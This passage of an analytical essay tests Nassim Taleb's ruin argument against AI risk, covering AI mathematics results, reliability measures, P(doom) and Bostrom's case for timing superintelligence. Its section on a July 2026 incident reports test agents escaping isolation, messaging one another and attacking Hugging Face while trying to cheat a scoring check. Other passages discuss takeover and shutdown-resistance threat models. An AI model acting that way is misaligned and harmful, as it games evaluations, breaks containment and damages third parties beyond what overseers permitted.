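Taleb has made no known comment on the AI incidents of 2026, but his silence doesn't show whether he thinks the danger is real. Holding a principle also doesn't oblige anyone to campaign about every case it might cover. The charge of inconsistency has to rest on what he told Walker, and there he rejected the claim that the suspicion is credible. That makes him consistent, though he may be wrong about AI.

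A weaker charge of inconsistency does hold up. Taleb and his co-authors warned that evidence of ruin comes too late to be useful, and Taleb then proposed to wait for evidence about AI. He can reconcile the two only if AI would show signs of multiplying well before it became impossible to stop. That interval could be short. A program that doubled its copies every day would go from one copy to more than a million in 20 days. Taleb would have to argue that people could notice and respond in time, and he hasn't done so.

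Taleb told Walker that if AI proved able to make itself smarter, that would be the time to impose constraints. This is the one commitment he made that others can check. If he came to believe that AI had made itself smarter but he still opposed constraints, the original charge of inconsistency would be correct.

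## Is the disagreement about what AI can do?

Taleb can keep his rule and not apply it to AI if he thinks AI is too weak to cause ruin. He and the pause campaigners would then agree on how to treat a technology that could end humanity, and disagree only about whether AI is one. Much of what he told Walker fits this explanation. So does his low opinion of language models, which he considers unreliable, unoriginal except by accident, and subject to the problem of induction.

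Taleb based that opinion mostly on the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. Even if all his criticisms still held, AI might not be safe, because a system can be dangerous without being reliable or original.

### Originality and the mathematics results of 2026

Taleb's claim about originality has fared worst. Mathematics is a good test of it because a computer can check a proof. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

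Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of unsolved problems from the many hundreds posed by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 that he considered both significant and difficult. None had a known solution in August 2026, so the models could not have learned one in training. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

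Epoch AI let Astra make further attempts, with larger budgets and less systematic methods, and Astra solved three more problems. The table counts all the attempts at the five problems.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
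| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These figures make luck a less likely explanation. If Astra had a 50% chance of solving problem 74 on each attempt, its chance of solving it six times in a row would be 1 in 64. Its successes on problems 548 and 571 look more like luck, but Astra still had to turn its idea into a proof that Lean would accept.

Such successes are still rare. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed, and all the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Having to write in Lean also held the models back. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, about distances between points, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single OpenAI release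 of more than 700 proofs.

At least one AI solution to a hard problem seems to have contained a new idea, though solving a hard problem doesn't always require one. Quanta Magazine describes a model solving a problem with a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it before. Related techniques led to solutions of other important problems within days. This is hard to reconcile with Taleb's view that a language model can produce only what makes sense given current information.

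Taleb could respond that people still choose the questions. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi argues that the barrier to a result is often just asking the right question and letting the model work. The post quotes a comment that two other models could prove one of the ten results OpenAI announced for Astra in August, once someone pointed them to it. Erdős and Bloom, not Astra, decided which of the 68 problems were worth solving. Taleb's argument may also still hold in markets, where a good idea loses its value as other people adopt it.

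AI companies' own announcements need checking too. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that none of Astra's ten August results had been peer reviewed, and that mathematicians still had to confirm that each Lean statement matched the original problem. The same article describes an OpenAI vice president's claim in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

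### Errors, and when they matter

Taleb's complaint about reliability has held up better. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI tools "do not rate their own confidence accurately". Readers therefore can't tell a firm result from a guess.

People and language models often attach different percentages to words such as "maybe", "probably" and "almost certain", according to a study that one of its researchers described in Fortune (2026). Someone who reads "likely" in a chatbot's answer may therefore get the wrong odds, even if the rest of the answer is right. Taleb made a related point in 2023, when he complained that ChatGPT used words without a fixed meaning.

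METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how reliably they complete tasks of different lengths. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR (2026) estimated this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which came out soon after Taleb began commenting on ChatGPT, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It later revised recent models' figures down by up to 20%. In 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

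All of these are software tasks, so we can infer little from the figures about medicine or diplomacy. A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can work unsupervised for 16 hours. The horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which would be terrible for a doctor or a pilot. METR also publishes a shorter horizon based on an 80% success rate.

How much a 50% failure rate matters depends on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone can recognise a success. If an AI fails at a task half the time, ten independent attempts have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one success. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can identify the attempt that worked. A patient who acts on the first answer doesn't benefit from repeated attempts. Taleb asked in 2024 why anyone who knew enough to catch ChatGPT's mistakes would use it. One answer is that a computer can sometimes catch the mistakes for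 the user.

Breaking into a computer is more like mathematics than medicine in this respect, because an attempt either works or doesn't. An unreliable model that can try many times may therefore be good at breaking into computers even if it gives poor advice.

### Induction

Philosophers disagree about what kind of reasoning language models do. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that the models generate text from learned patterns and only appear to reason from evidence to its best explanation (abduction). Taleb's view is close to this.

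Pietsch, in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, agrees that the models rely on induction, but thinks they do more than count cases. He calls their method variational induction, which identifies the differences between cases that change the result. For example, a gardener who waters only one of two similar plants learns something about the effect of water. Seeing a thousand white swans teaches little about what makes a swan white, because their color never varies. If Pietsch is right, the models are less exposed to Taleb's objection but not immune to it, because they can't learn the effect of something that never varied in their data.

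The problem of induction doesn't affect a finished proof. A model may have found the proof by guessing from past examples, but if each step is valid, no future case can overturn it. The problem is much more serious in the areas Taleb studies, such as wars, epidemics and markets, where no program can check a forecast and the decisive event may be missing from the historical record.

In those areas, however, it is a reason to worry about AI. If many banks relied on one model trained on data from calm decades, they would all underestimate the same crash. Taleb's criticism implies that people shouldn't trust AI with such decisions, but they may do so anyway.

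### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. Agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

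The agents were dangerous even though they were unreliable. They had already worked out the answers to the test, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. The attack grew out of their attempts to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never added.

METR had to get through more than a thousand very long transcripts in a short time for its own investigation, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable".

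The incident weakens some of Taleb's reasons for calm more than others. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so they showed some of the autonomy he had doubted. But they didn't multiply in the sense he meant, since OpenAI had launched them all and the group grew as more of them discovered the messages. The incident also didn't show that AI can resist a shutdown, because the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

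But people have to notice a problem before they can switch anything off. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

### Which dangers need high ability

Taleb ranks pandemics as the greatest danger, though a virus has no intelligence. A virus is dangerous because it spreads, and it can spread even when most attempts at infection fail. Suppose each copy of a computer program makes 100 attempts to infect other machines and, on average, 98 fail. Each copy still produces two new ones, so each generation is twice as large as the last. If better security cuts the success rate to half a percent, each copy produces only half a new one on average, and the outbreak dies out. The program's skill matters less here than how many machines it can reach and how good their security is.

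An AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control away from people, would need much more. The systems would have to obtain resources, avoid detection and overcome human attempts to stop them, and a mistake at any point could give them away. If a plan had 100 steps and the system couldn't recover from an error, it would succeed about 37% of the time if it got each step right 99% of the time, and about 0.6% of the time at 95% per step. Unreliability therefore offers real protection, though less if the system can notice and repair its own mistakes.

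AI systems in early 2026 seem to have been unable to reliably resist being shut down. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a second-hand summary of a METR study, covers agents that four leading AI companies were using internally. It reports that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but couldn't have made them robust against people actively trying to shut them down. This supports Taleb's point about switching off computers, at least for the models of that time.

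| Danger | What AI would have to do | Would errors prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Many services fail together because they use the same faulty model | Nothing difficult | No, errors would cause it |
| A program copies itself across networks | Infect machines faster than people can clean them | Not if failed attempts cost little |
| Someone uses AI to help cause mass deaths | Give correct help with difficult technical work | Sometimes, if the person can't spot them |
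| AI permanently takes control from people | Carry out long plans against opposition | Often, unless AI can correct them |

Taleb's low opinion of language models is therefore a reason to doubt an AI takeover, but hardly one to doubt that AI could cause a widespread failure. He would need another reason to dismiss that danger, and one may be that the failure would be reversible. A program that brought down the power grid would also stop itself, because it needs electricity and working computers. A worldwide failure of banks or hospitals could kill many people but still leave survivors able to rebuild.

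A simple system could probably threaten everyone only if people connected it to something that already can, such as nuclear weapons. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook reflected sunlight for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, helped avert disaster by judging that the alarm was false. The satellites weren't intelligent, but they were part of a system built to launch missiles in response. An unreliable AI system in the same position could also be a ruin risk.

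Someone can thus reject the idea of superintelligence and still want governments to restrain AI companies. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, writes that nobody has any idea how to make current AI powerful enough to build cutting-edge systems on its own. He still calls for intervention, because he thinks the pursuit of superintelligence leads AI companies to run reckless experiments. Taleb could take the same position without thinking more highly of language models.

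### Predicting the wheel

In *The Black Swan*, Taleb explains why inventions are hard to predict by imagining a Stone Age thinker who has to forecast the future for his tribe's chief planner. If the thinker leaves out the wheel, he will "miss pretty much all of the action". But if he can predict the wheel, he already knows what one looks like and is on his way to building it.

The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes this passage with approval, then attacks a similar argument by the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, his colleague at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm. Hattiangadi had said in a video that fears of an AI catastrophe assume that machines will become smarter than people, and that this depends on machines being able to build smarter machines. She argued that nobody can say what operations that would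 involve, because anyone who knew would already have built such a machine. She concluded that there is "no rational basis for concern" about AI becoming smarter than people. Her argument applies only to dangers that need high ability, because she set aside harm that people cause with machines and harm that machines cause by accident.

Häggström replies that the argument would apply to any technology that doesn't exist yet. It would make economists' growth forecasts baseless, since they depend on new technology. It would also mean that the physicist Ernest Rutherford was justified in saying, on 11 September 1933, that people who hoped to get power from atoms were "talking moonshine". The next day another physicist, Leo Szilard, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By the same argument, the August 1939 letter in which Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons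 would have been unjustified.

Without foresight, people would have to learn about new technologies by trial and error. Häggström accepts that this has mostly served humanity well, because when an inventor died in a crash, others could learn from it and improve the design. He doubts that people would get a second chance after a failure with superintelligence. Taleb makes the same distinction between tinkering and ruin.

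Häggström is right that not knowing how to build something is a poor reason to ignore it. His example of the letter is less decisive than it looks, because scientists had discovered nuclear fission by 1939. Hattiangadi could answer that self-improving AI has no comparable evidence behind it, but she would then be arguing about the evidence, as Häggström wants. He recommends technical papers on whether AI research could accelerate itself.

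Her premise is also doubtful, because AI developers don't need to know what operations a model will use. They train it and find out afterwards what it can do. Nobody at OpenAI could have written down Astra's solutions to the Erdős problems in advance.

The wheel passage counts against confidence on either side. A forecaster who predicts superintelligence by 2030 would need some idea of how to build it and how long that would take. A sceptic who rules it out would need at least as much knowledge, because they would have to know that every method people might try by then will fail. Most of the inventions people imagine arrive late or never, so a sceptic who bets against a particular one by a particular date is usually right. But that doesn't justify near-certainty, and by the 2014 paper's reasoning the remaining doubt is a reason for caution.

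This argument is weaker against vaguer forecasts. The Stone Age thinker couldn't have described the wheel, but he could have said that somebody would probably find an easier way to move heavy loads. A 10% chance of superintelligence by a certain date is a forecast of this kind.

The passage also applies to safety. Making superintelligence safe might require inventions that nobody can describe yet, so it is hard to be confident that developers will find them in time, but also hard to be as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares.

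In October 2026, InternetUA attributed to Taleb the statement that nobody can predict which innovations will make AI effective. That statement fits the passage much better than his "so many steps" remark to Walker, because nobody can count the steps to an invention they can't describe.

### What Taleb could say to settle the matter

Taleb's statements so far only partly support this explanation. When he asked to see whether AI could make itself smarter, he made his verdict depend on what AI can do. But he also said that people can't put constraints on research ahead of time, and that objection would apply however capable AI became.

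A comment from Taleb on the July incident would help test the explanation. If he said the incident changed nothing because the agents couldn't copy themselves or resist a shutdown, he would be naming abilities he thinks AI lacks, which would support the explanation. It would be supported even more strongly if he changed his mind, for example by accepting that AI could improve itself and then calling for constraints.

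The explanation would fail if Taleb accepted that AI had these abilities and still saw no case for precaution. He might say, for example, that people could always contain it, or that his rule was never meant for software. Praise for language models would be much weaker evidence against the explanation, because he could accept that they do original mathematics and still consider them no more dangerous than a calculator.

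An interviewer could settle most of this by asking Taleb whether developers should have to show that an AI system is safe before building it, if the system could copy itself, improve itself and resist a shutdown. If he said yes, his disagreement with the pause campaigners would be mainly about what AI can do, whereas a no would mean they disagree about whether to require developers to show safety first.

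## Do safety advocates misapply the ruin argument?

Even if AI could do everything that pause campaigners fear, the ruin argument might not support a pause. Taleb and his co-authors meant it for repeated dangers that spread and that people can avoid by doing nothing. Superintelligence might arrive only once, and refusing to build it might leave humanity exposed to disasters it could have prevented. Campaigners also quote probabilities of doom, a kind of forecast Taleb distrusts, and they don't always explain how the harm would spread. Few of them cite Taleb, so departing from his argument isn't necessarily a mistake, but they need their own reasoning where they do.

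### One event or many

At a constant risk, repeated exposure makes ruin certain, but the risk from AI might change as developers learn. If p_k is the chance of ruin at exposure number k, for those who have survived that long, the chance of surviving n exposures is

(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

Over the long run, the chance of survival falls to zero if the sum of the risks from each exposure grows without limit, but it levels off above zero if the sum is finite and no single exposure is sure to be fatal. The finite case is easiest to see when the sum is below 100%, because the total chance of ruin can't be larger than the sum.

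| Risk at each exposure | Sum of the risks | Survival after 20 exposures | Survival in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | No limit | 12% | Zero |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the exposure) | No limit | 69% | Zero |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (halving each time) | 20% | 81% | 81% |
| 10% once, then nothing | 10% | 90% | 90% |

In the second row, each exposure is safer than the last, but ruin is still certain eventually, although the chance of survival is still 24% after a million exposures. Developers who expect to make AI safe through practice need the risk to fall faster than it does in this row. Nobody knows whether the risk from AI is falling at all, since safety research may reduce the risk from each new generation while greater capability increases it.

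The fourth row is the single event that many campaigners fear, and repetition adds nothing to their case there. But AI could also do permanent damage gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller, connected disruptions push society past the point of recovery. Each of these disruptions leaves society weaker, so the risk should rise from one to the next. A 1% risk that grows by a tenth each time leaves a 56% chance of surviving 20 exposures, compared with 82% if it stays at 1%.

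A campaigner could also count superintelligence as one gamble in a series of dangerous technologies. But supporters of superintelligence expect it to end the series by protecting people from later dangers.

That leaves the claim that extinction is an infinite loss, which applies even to a single gamble but is open to the Pascal objection.

### P(doom) and Taleb's view of forecasting

Taleb's *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) sets out the mathematics behind his distrust of yes-or-no (binary) forecasts. Two dangers can be equally probable but differ enormously in expected harm.

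Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a pandemic that kills more than a million people. Multiplying 1% by a million gives an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year, but that assumes each such pandemic kills exactly a million. In the fat-tailed distributions Taleb uses, the probability of exceeding a level K is proportional to K^(−α), where a smaller α means a fatter tail. The average size of events above K is then α/(α − 1) times K. If α is 1.5, these pandemics kill 3 million people on average, and the expected toll is 30,000 a year. If α is 1.1 and the probability is still 1%, the average is 11 million and the expected toll is 110,000 a year.

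When α is 1 or less, the formula gives no finite average. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) found extremely fat tails in the death tolls of epidemics over the past 2,500 years, with an estimated α below 1. A pandemic can't kill more people than are alive, so the true average is finite, but the few largest pandemics account for nearly all of it. Taleb uses the phrase "payoff swamps probability" to sum this up in his textbook.

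A 10% chance of "an AI disaster" would therefore mean little to Taleb if the disaster could kill anything from a thousand people to everyone. He writes that fat-tailed domains have no "typical" disaster. That objection doesn't apply to extinction, which resembles a question Taleb accepts as binary, namely whether a single patient will survive for a given period. Whether it applies to a forecast of doom therefore depends on what the forecaster means by doom. The AI Impacts survey of researchers counted permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and life under disempowerment might be anything from comfortable to horrible.

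Even a well-defined probability has to be estimated from evidence. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) write in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that an analyst would need about 10^14 observations to estimate the average of one common fat-tailed distribution as reliably as 30 observations give the average of a bell curve. They recommend studying the shape of the tail instead, which takes much less data. Researchers have centuries of data on pandemics, but there has never been an AI catastrophe, so they can't measure that tail either. Druzin and colleagues describe the P(doom) figures people quote as individual experts' assessments.

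Campaigners don't need the figures, since the 2014 rule doesn't require any. Druzin and colleagues say that most experts who warn of an existential threat argue that the risk is unclear and so nobody can discount it, without claiming it is likely. That is close to Taleb's own position on untested changes to a whole system.

A campaigner could also present P(doom) as a warning. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, a leading American infectious disease official, said that infections in the United States could reach 100,000 a day. Taleb and colleagues argue in the 2020 paper that nobody should judge this as a forecast, because Fauci was describing what might happen if people did nothing. A P(doom) meant as a warning should likewise come with its conditions. Someone might put the risk at 20% if companies race each other and 2% under a strict treaty, and a single figure between the two would hide the reason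 for wanting a treaty.

The 2020 paper also supports acting before the evidence arrives, in stronger terms than Taleb has used about AI. It responds to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who had complained early in the pandemic that governments were making decisions without reliable data. The paper argues that more data about ordinary events reveals little about extreme ones, and that an existential risk should be "killed in the egg, when it is still cheap to do so". It compares waiting for data to letting an asteroid hit Earth to see what it does.

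The ruin argument applies more clearly to asteroids than to the superintelligence that campaigners warn about. Asteroids have hit Earth before, and physicists can calculate the path and force of the next one. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and no theory predicts its behavior with similar precision. Taleb and his co-authors also call some risk claims "frivolous" and limit precaution to systemic risks from processes that multiply.

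The campaigners could therefore drop P(doom) from their case if they only want to show that the danger is credible. But they need probabilities when somebody claims that refusing to build AI is dangerous too.

### When refusing AI also risks ruin

Taleb and colleagues mostly write as though people can avoid ruin by abstaining. Some readers of Gelman's blog post about their paper questioned this. One recalled that the psychologist Jon Baron had called the precautionary principle an example of omission bias, the habit of judging harm from an action more severely than the same harm from doing nothing. When another reader defended Taleb by imagining that modified crops indirectly killed all the bees, someone replied that the crops might just as well save the bees from an extinction that was already coming.

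If extinction is an infinite loss, preventing it is an infinite gain, so the sensible comparison is between the chances of survival. Suppose dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% risk of human extinction each year, and a superintelligence that turned out well would cut this to 0.01%. The table compares never building it with building it at once, at two levels of risk. These figures are invented.

| Choice | Survival over 100 years | Survival over 1,000 years |
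|---|---|---|
| Never build superintelligence | 90.5% | 37% |
| Build it now at a 5% risk | 94.1% | 86% |
| Build it now at a 10% risk | 89.1% | 81% |

Building superintelligence improves the odds of survival over a century if its risk is below about 8.6%. Over a thousand years, that limit rises to about 59%. This applies Taleb's own point about repetition to the dangers people would keep facing without AI.

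*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models a trade-off of this kind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The post adds that selfish people who care about their own survival should accept even more risk, so techniques that make AI safer might only encourage them to build it sooner.

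But people can also wait. Suppose the risk from superintelligence starts at 10% and safety research cuts it by a tenth of its current level every year. The first year of waiting lowers that risk by one percentage point and adds only 0.1 points of background risk. Waiting continues to reduce the total risk until the risk from superintelligence is down to about 1%, which takes 22 years. Humanity's chance of surviving the century would then be about 96%, higher than for any choice in the table. Someone who accepts that abstaining is dangerous can therefore still favour a long pause, provided that safety research makes progress during it. If it makes none, each year of waiting only adds background risk.

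Taleb's best answer to the example would be to question the background risk. Going by the record of mass extinctions, the natural risk is around one in 100 million a year, or one in a million over a century. If nature were the only threat, a gamble on superintelligence with a risk of more than one in a million would reduce humanity's chance of surviving the century. The case for gambling depends on dangers that people have created, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, and reducing those directly would be a simpler remedy. But governments may not be willing to disarm or prepare for pandemics, and if they aren't, that remedy isn't really available.

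### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues that people alive today would gain from having it fairly soon. Hunt and Yampolskiy had called building it riskier than Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks it is more like risky heart surgery. A patient who has the operation may die on the table but could gain many years, while one who goes without it faces a small risk of death every day, and these risks add up. The disease stands for ageing and all the other causes of death, which together kill 170,000 people a day.

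His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose risk of death is about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

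which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should accept a 97% risk today, because waiting may make AI safer. When he assumes the risk falls over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop a system capable of superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. Taleb told Walker something similar, that people can restrict the release of a technology but not research on it. Both approaches require the system to stay contained while researchers study it.

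Bostrom and Taleb differ over what is lost when humanity dies out. Bostrom counts only the people who exist now. Since they will all die eventually, extinction would take some decades of life from each of them, a finite loss that longer lives could outweigh. Taleb and colleagues also count the "value placed on a future that ceases to exist". They reject any comparison between one person's death and the end of civilisation, calling it "an inappropriate ego trip". Surgery is a local risk by their definition, because the patient's death doesn't kill anyone else.

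Bostrom also posted his paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. A comment there points to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could stand for the fraction of people expected to die. His calculation would then justify killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. It would also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of one person in ten. Taleb and his co-authors would consider the risk of extinction far worse, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people.

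Other commenters objected that the restriction to existing people determines the result. One altered the model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, and found the results very sensitive to the change. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the restricted view is the whole truth, and was working out the consequences of one position that philosophers take seriously. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. In the paper he notes his 2003 finding that very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who counts future people, if they reduce existential risk.

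Several commenters thought Bostrom had offered a false choice between superintelligence and ordinary death. Medical research might slow ageing without superintelligence, and Bostrom agreed that progress in slowing ageing would make a longer wait better for people alive today. Others feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI, which a calculation in years of life would count as a success if the captives lived long enough.

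Olle Häggström objects that most people have had no say over superintelligence, whereas a patient decides whether to have an operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, he concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He also worries that policymakers will take Bostrom's numbers literally. Bostrom says his calculations don't imply particular policies on their own, but readers can easily miss that caveat. Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, summarised Bostrom's paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

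Some of Bostrom's criticisms of a pause don't depend on whose lives count. Work on AI might move to less cooperative countries, or into military programmes with less oversight. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced very suddenly once it ended. Governments might keep the system of control they built to enforce the pause. Taleb and his co-authors recommend abstention and distrust active countermeasures. A worldwide pause involves both, because companies would only have to stop work, but governments would have to build a new system to enforce the pause.

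Bostrom's paper shows that anyone who uses the ruin argument against AI has to care about people who haven't been born, and should say so. It doesn't refute the argument itself.

### What spreads, and what makes the harm permanent

Taleb told Walker that he saw no reason to stop AI. He doubted that it could multiply, and he thought people could shut it down. He did not mention repetition, P(doom) or other existential risks. The campaigners therefore have to explain what would spread and what would prevent people from undoing the harm.

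One of Gelman's readers complained that Taleb never gives a method for telling which risks are systemic. But AI can be compared with the 2014 paper's example of genetically modified crops, whose genes spread to wild plants and can't be recalled.

Multiplication matters so much to Taleb partly because uncertainty about the growth rate raises the expected harm. Suppose one copy of a harmful program will double either 5 or 15 times before anyone stops it, with equal probability. The average is 10 doublings, which would produce 1,024 copies, but the average number of copies is (32 + 32,768)/2, or 16,400. Taleb and colleagues make this point about epidemic deaths in the 2020 paper.

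The closest match to genetically modified crops is a company publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can copy the file, so the company can't undo the release, but the harm might still be reversible. If criminals used the model for fraud, the losses would be recoverable even though the model remained in circulation. A campaigner would have to show that the model could help somebody do irreversible damage, for instance by designing a virus, which is more detail than Taleb demanded about crops.

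Self-improvement is a different kind of multiplication, in which capability grows even if the number of copies doesn't. Hunt and Yampolskiy consider AI that improves itself the most dangerous kind, because it might lead to an "intelligence explosion". That depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If each round yields half the gain of the one before, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, but if each yields 10% more, the total grows without limit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as much like earlier technologies, rejects scenarios of very fast growth. People who share that view think the process that would most alarm Taleb won't happen.

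*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* describes a gradual catastrophe that spreads through society's dependence on AI, much as the 2008 crash spread through the banks. The scenario's weak point is that the damage may not be permanent. The world recovered from 2008, so a campaigner has to explain why people couldn't go back to working without AI. One possible reason is that they would have lost the skills or institutions they once used.

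An AI takeover fits one of Taleb's definitions but may not fit another. In the 2014 paper, the main test is whether global harm is possible, and a takeover would qualify. In the 2020 paper, Taleb and his co-authors restrict precaution to processes that multiply. A takeover might not involve one, because a superintelligence that decided to kill everyone wouldn't have to start as a local problem and spread. But it would be odd to exclude a danger to everyone because it arrived all at once, and the 2020 paper itself uses an asteroid, which doesn't multiply, to argue for acting early.

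If an AI takeover killed everyone, permanence would be the easier part of the argument to establish. If people only lost control, they might regain it, as they have from many rulers who expected to stay in power forever. Campaigners would answer that no earlier ruler had such a large advantage in ability over its subjects as AI would have. That answer depends on how capable AI becomes, and Taleb disagrees with them about that.

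Read, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, is alarmed about AI. An abstract on a University of Vienna website says that he explores "the insanity of a world in which AI is largely unregulated" and what it implies for political action. He goes further than his writing on climate suggested, and further than Taleb. But wanting regulation is compatible with ordinary risk management, so the phrase doesn't show that Read would apply the 2014 rule to AI and forbid it until someone proves it safe.

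### Which uses of the argument survive

Most of the campaigners' uses of the ruin argument survive, but each requires premises that they often leave out.

| Use of the argument | Added premises |
|---|---|
| Developers must show that a model is safe before they publish its weights | The model could plausibly help cause global, permanent harm |
| Each new generation of AI adds to the risk, until ruin is certain | The risks don't shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite |
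| Nobody should gamble on superintelligence, however small the risk | Future generations count, losing them outweighs any finite benefit, and abstaining is much safer |
| Developers should pause until AI is safer | Waiting reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds in other risks |
| Nobody should ever build superintelligence | People can keep the other dangers very low without it |

The first is closest to Taleb's argument about crops and needs the fewest extra premises. The last is the hardest to defend, because even a small background risk adds up to a large one over a long enough period. A campaigner who says only that a 10% chance of extinction is too high is weighing risks against benefits in the ordinary way, not using the ruin argument.

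Campaigners mostly want to stop companies from training dangerous models, and a rule about publishing weights wouldn't do that. To extend the rule to training, they would have to show that a model could do global harm before anyone decided to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test that was supposed to isolate them. The damage was limited and repairable, but the attack makes it harder to assume that AI research stays in the laboratory.
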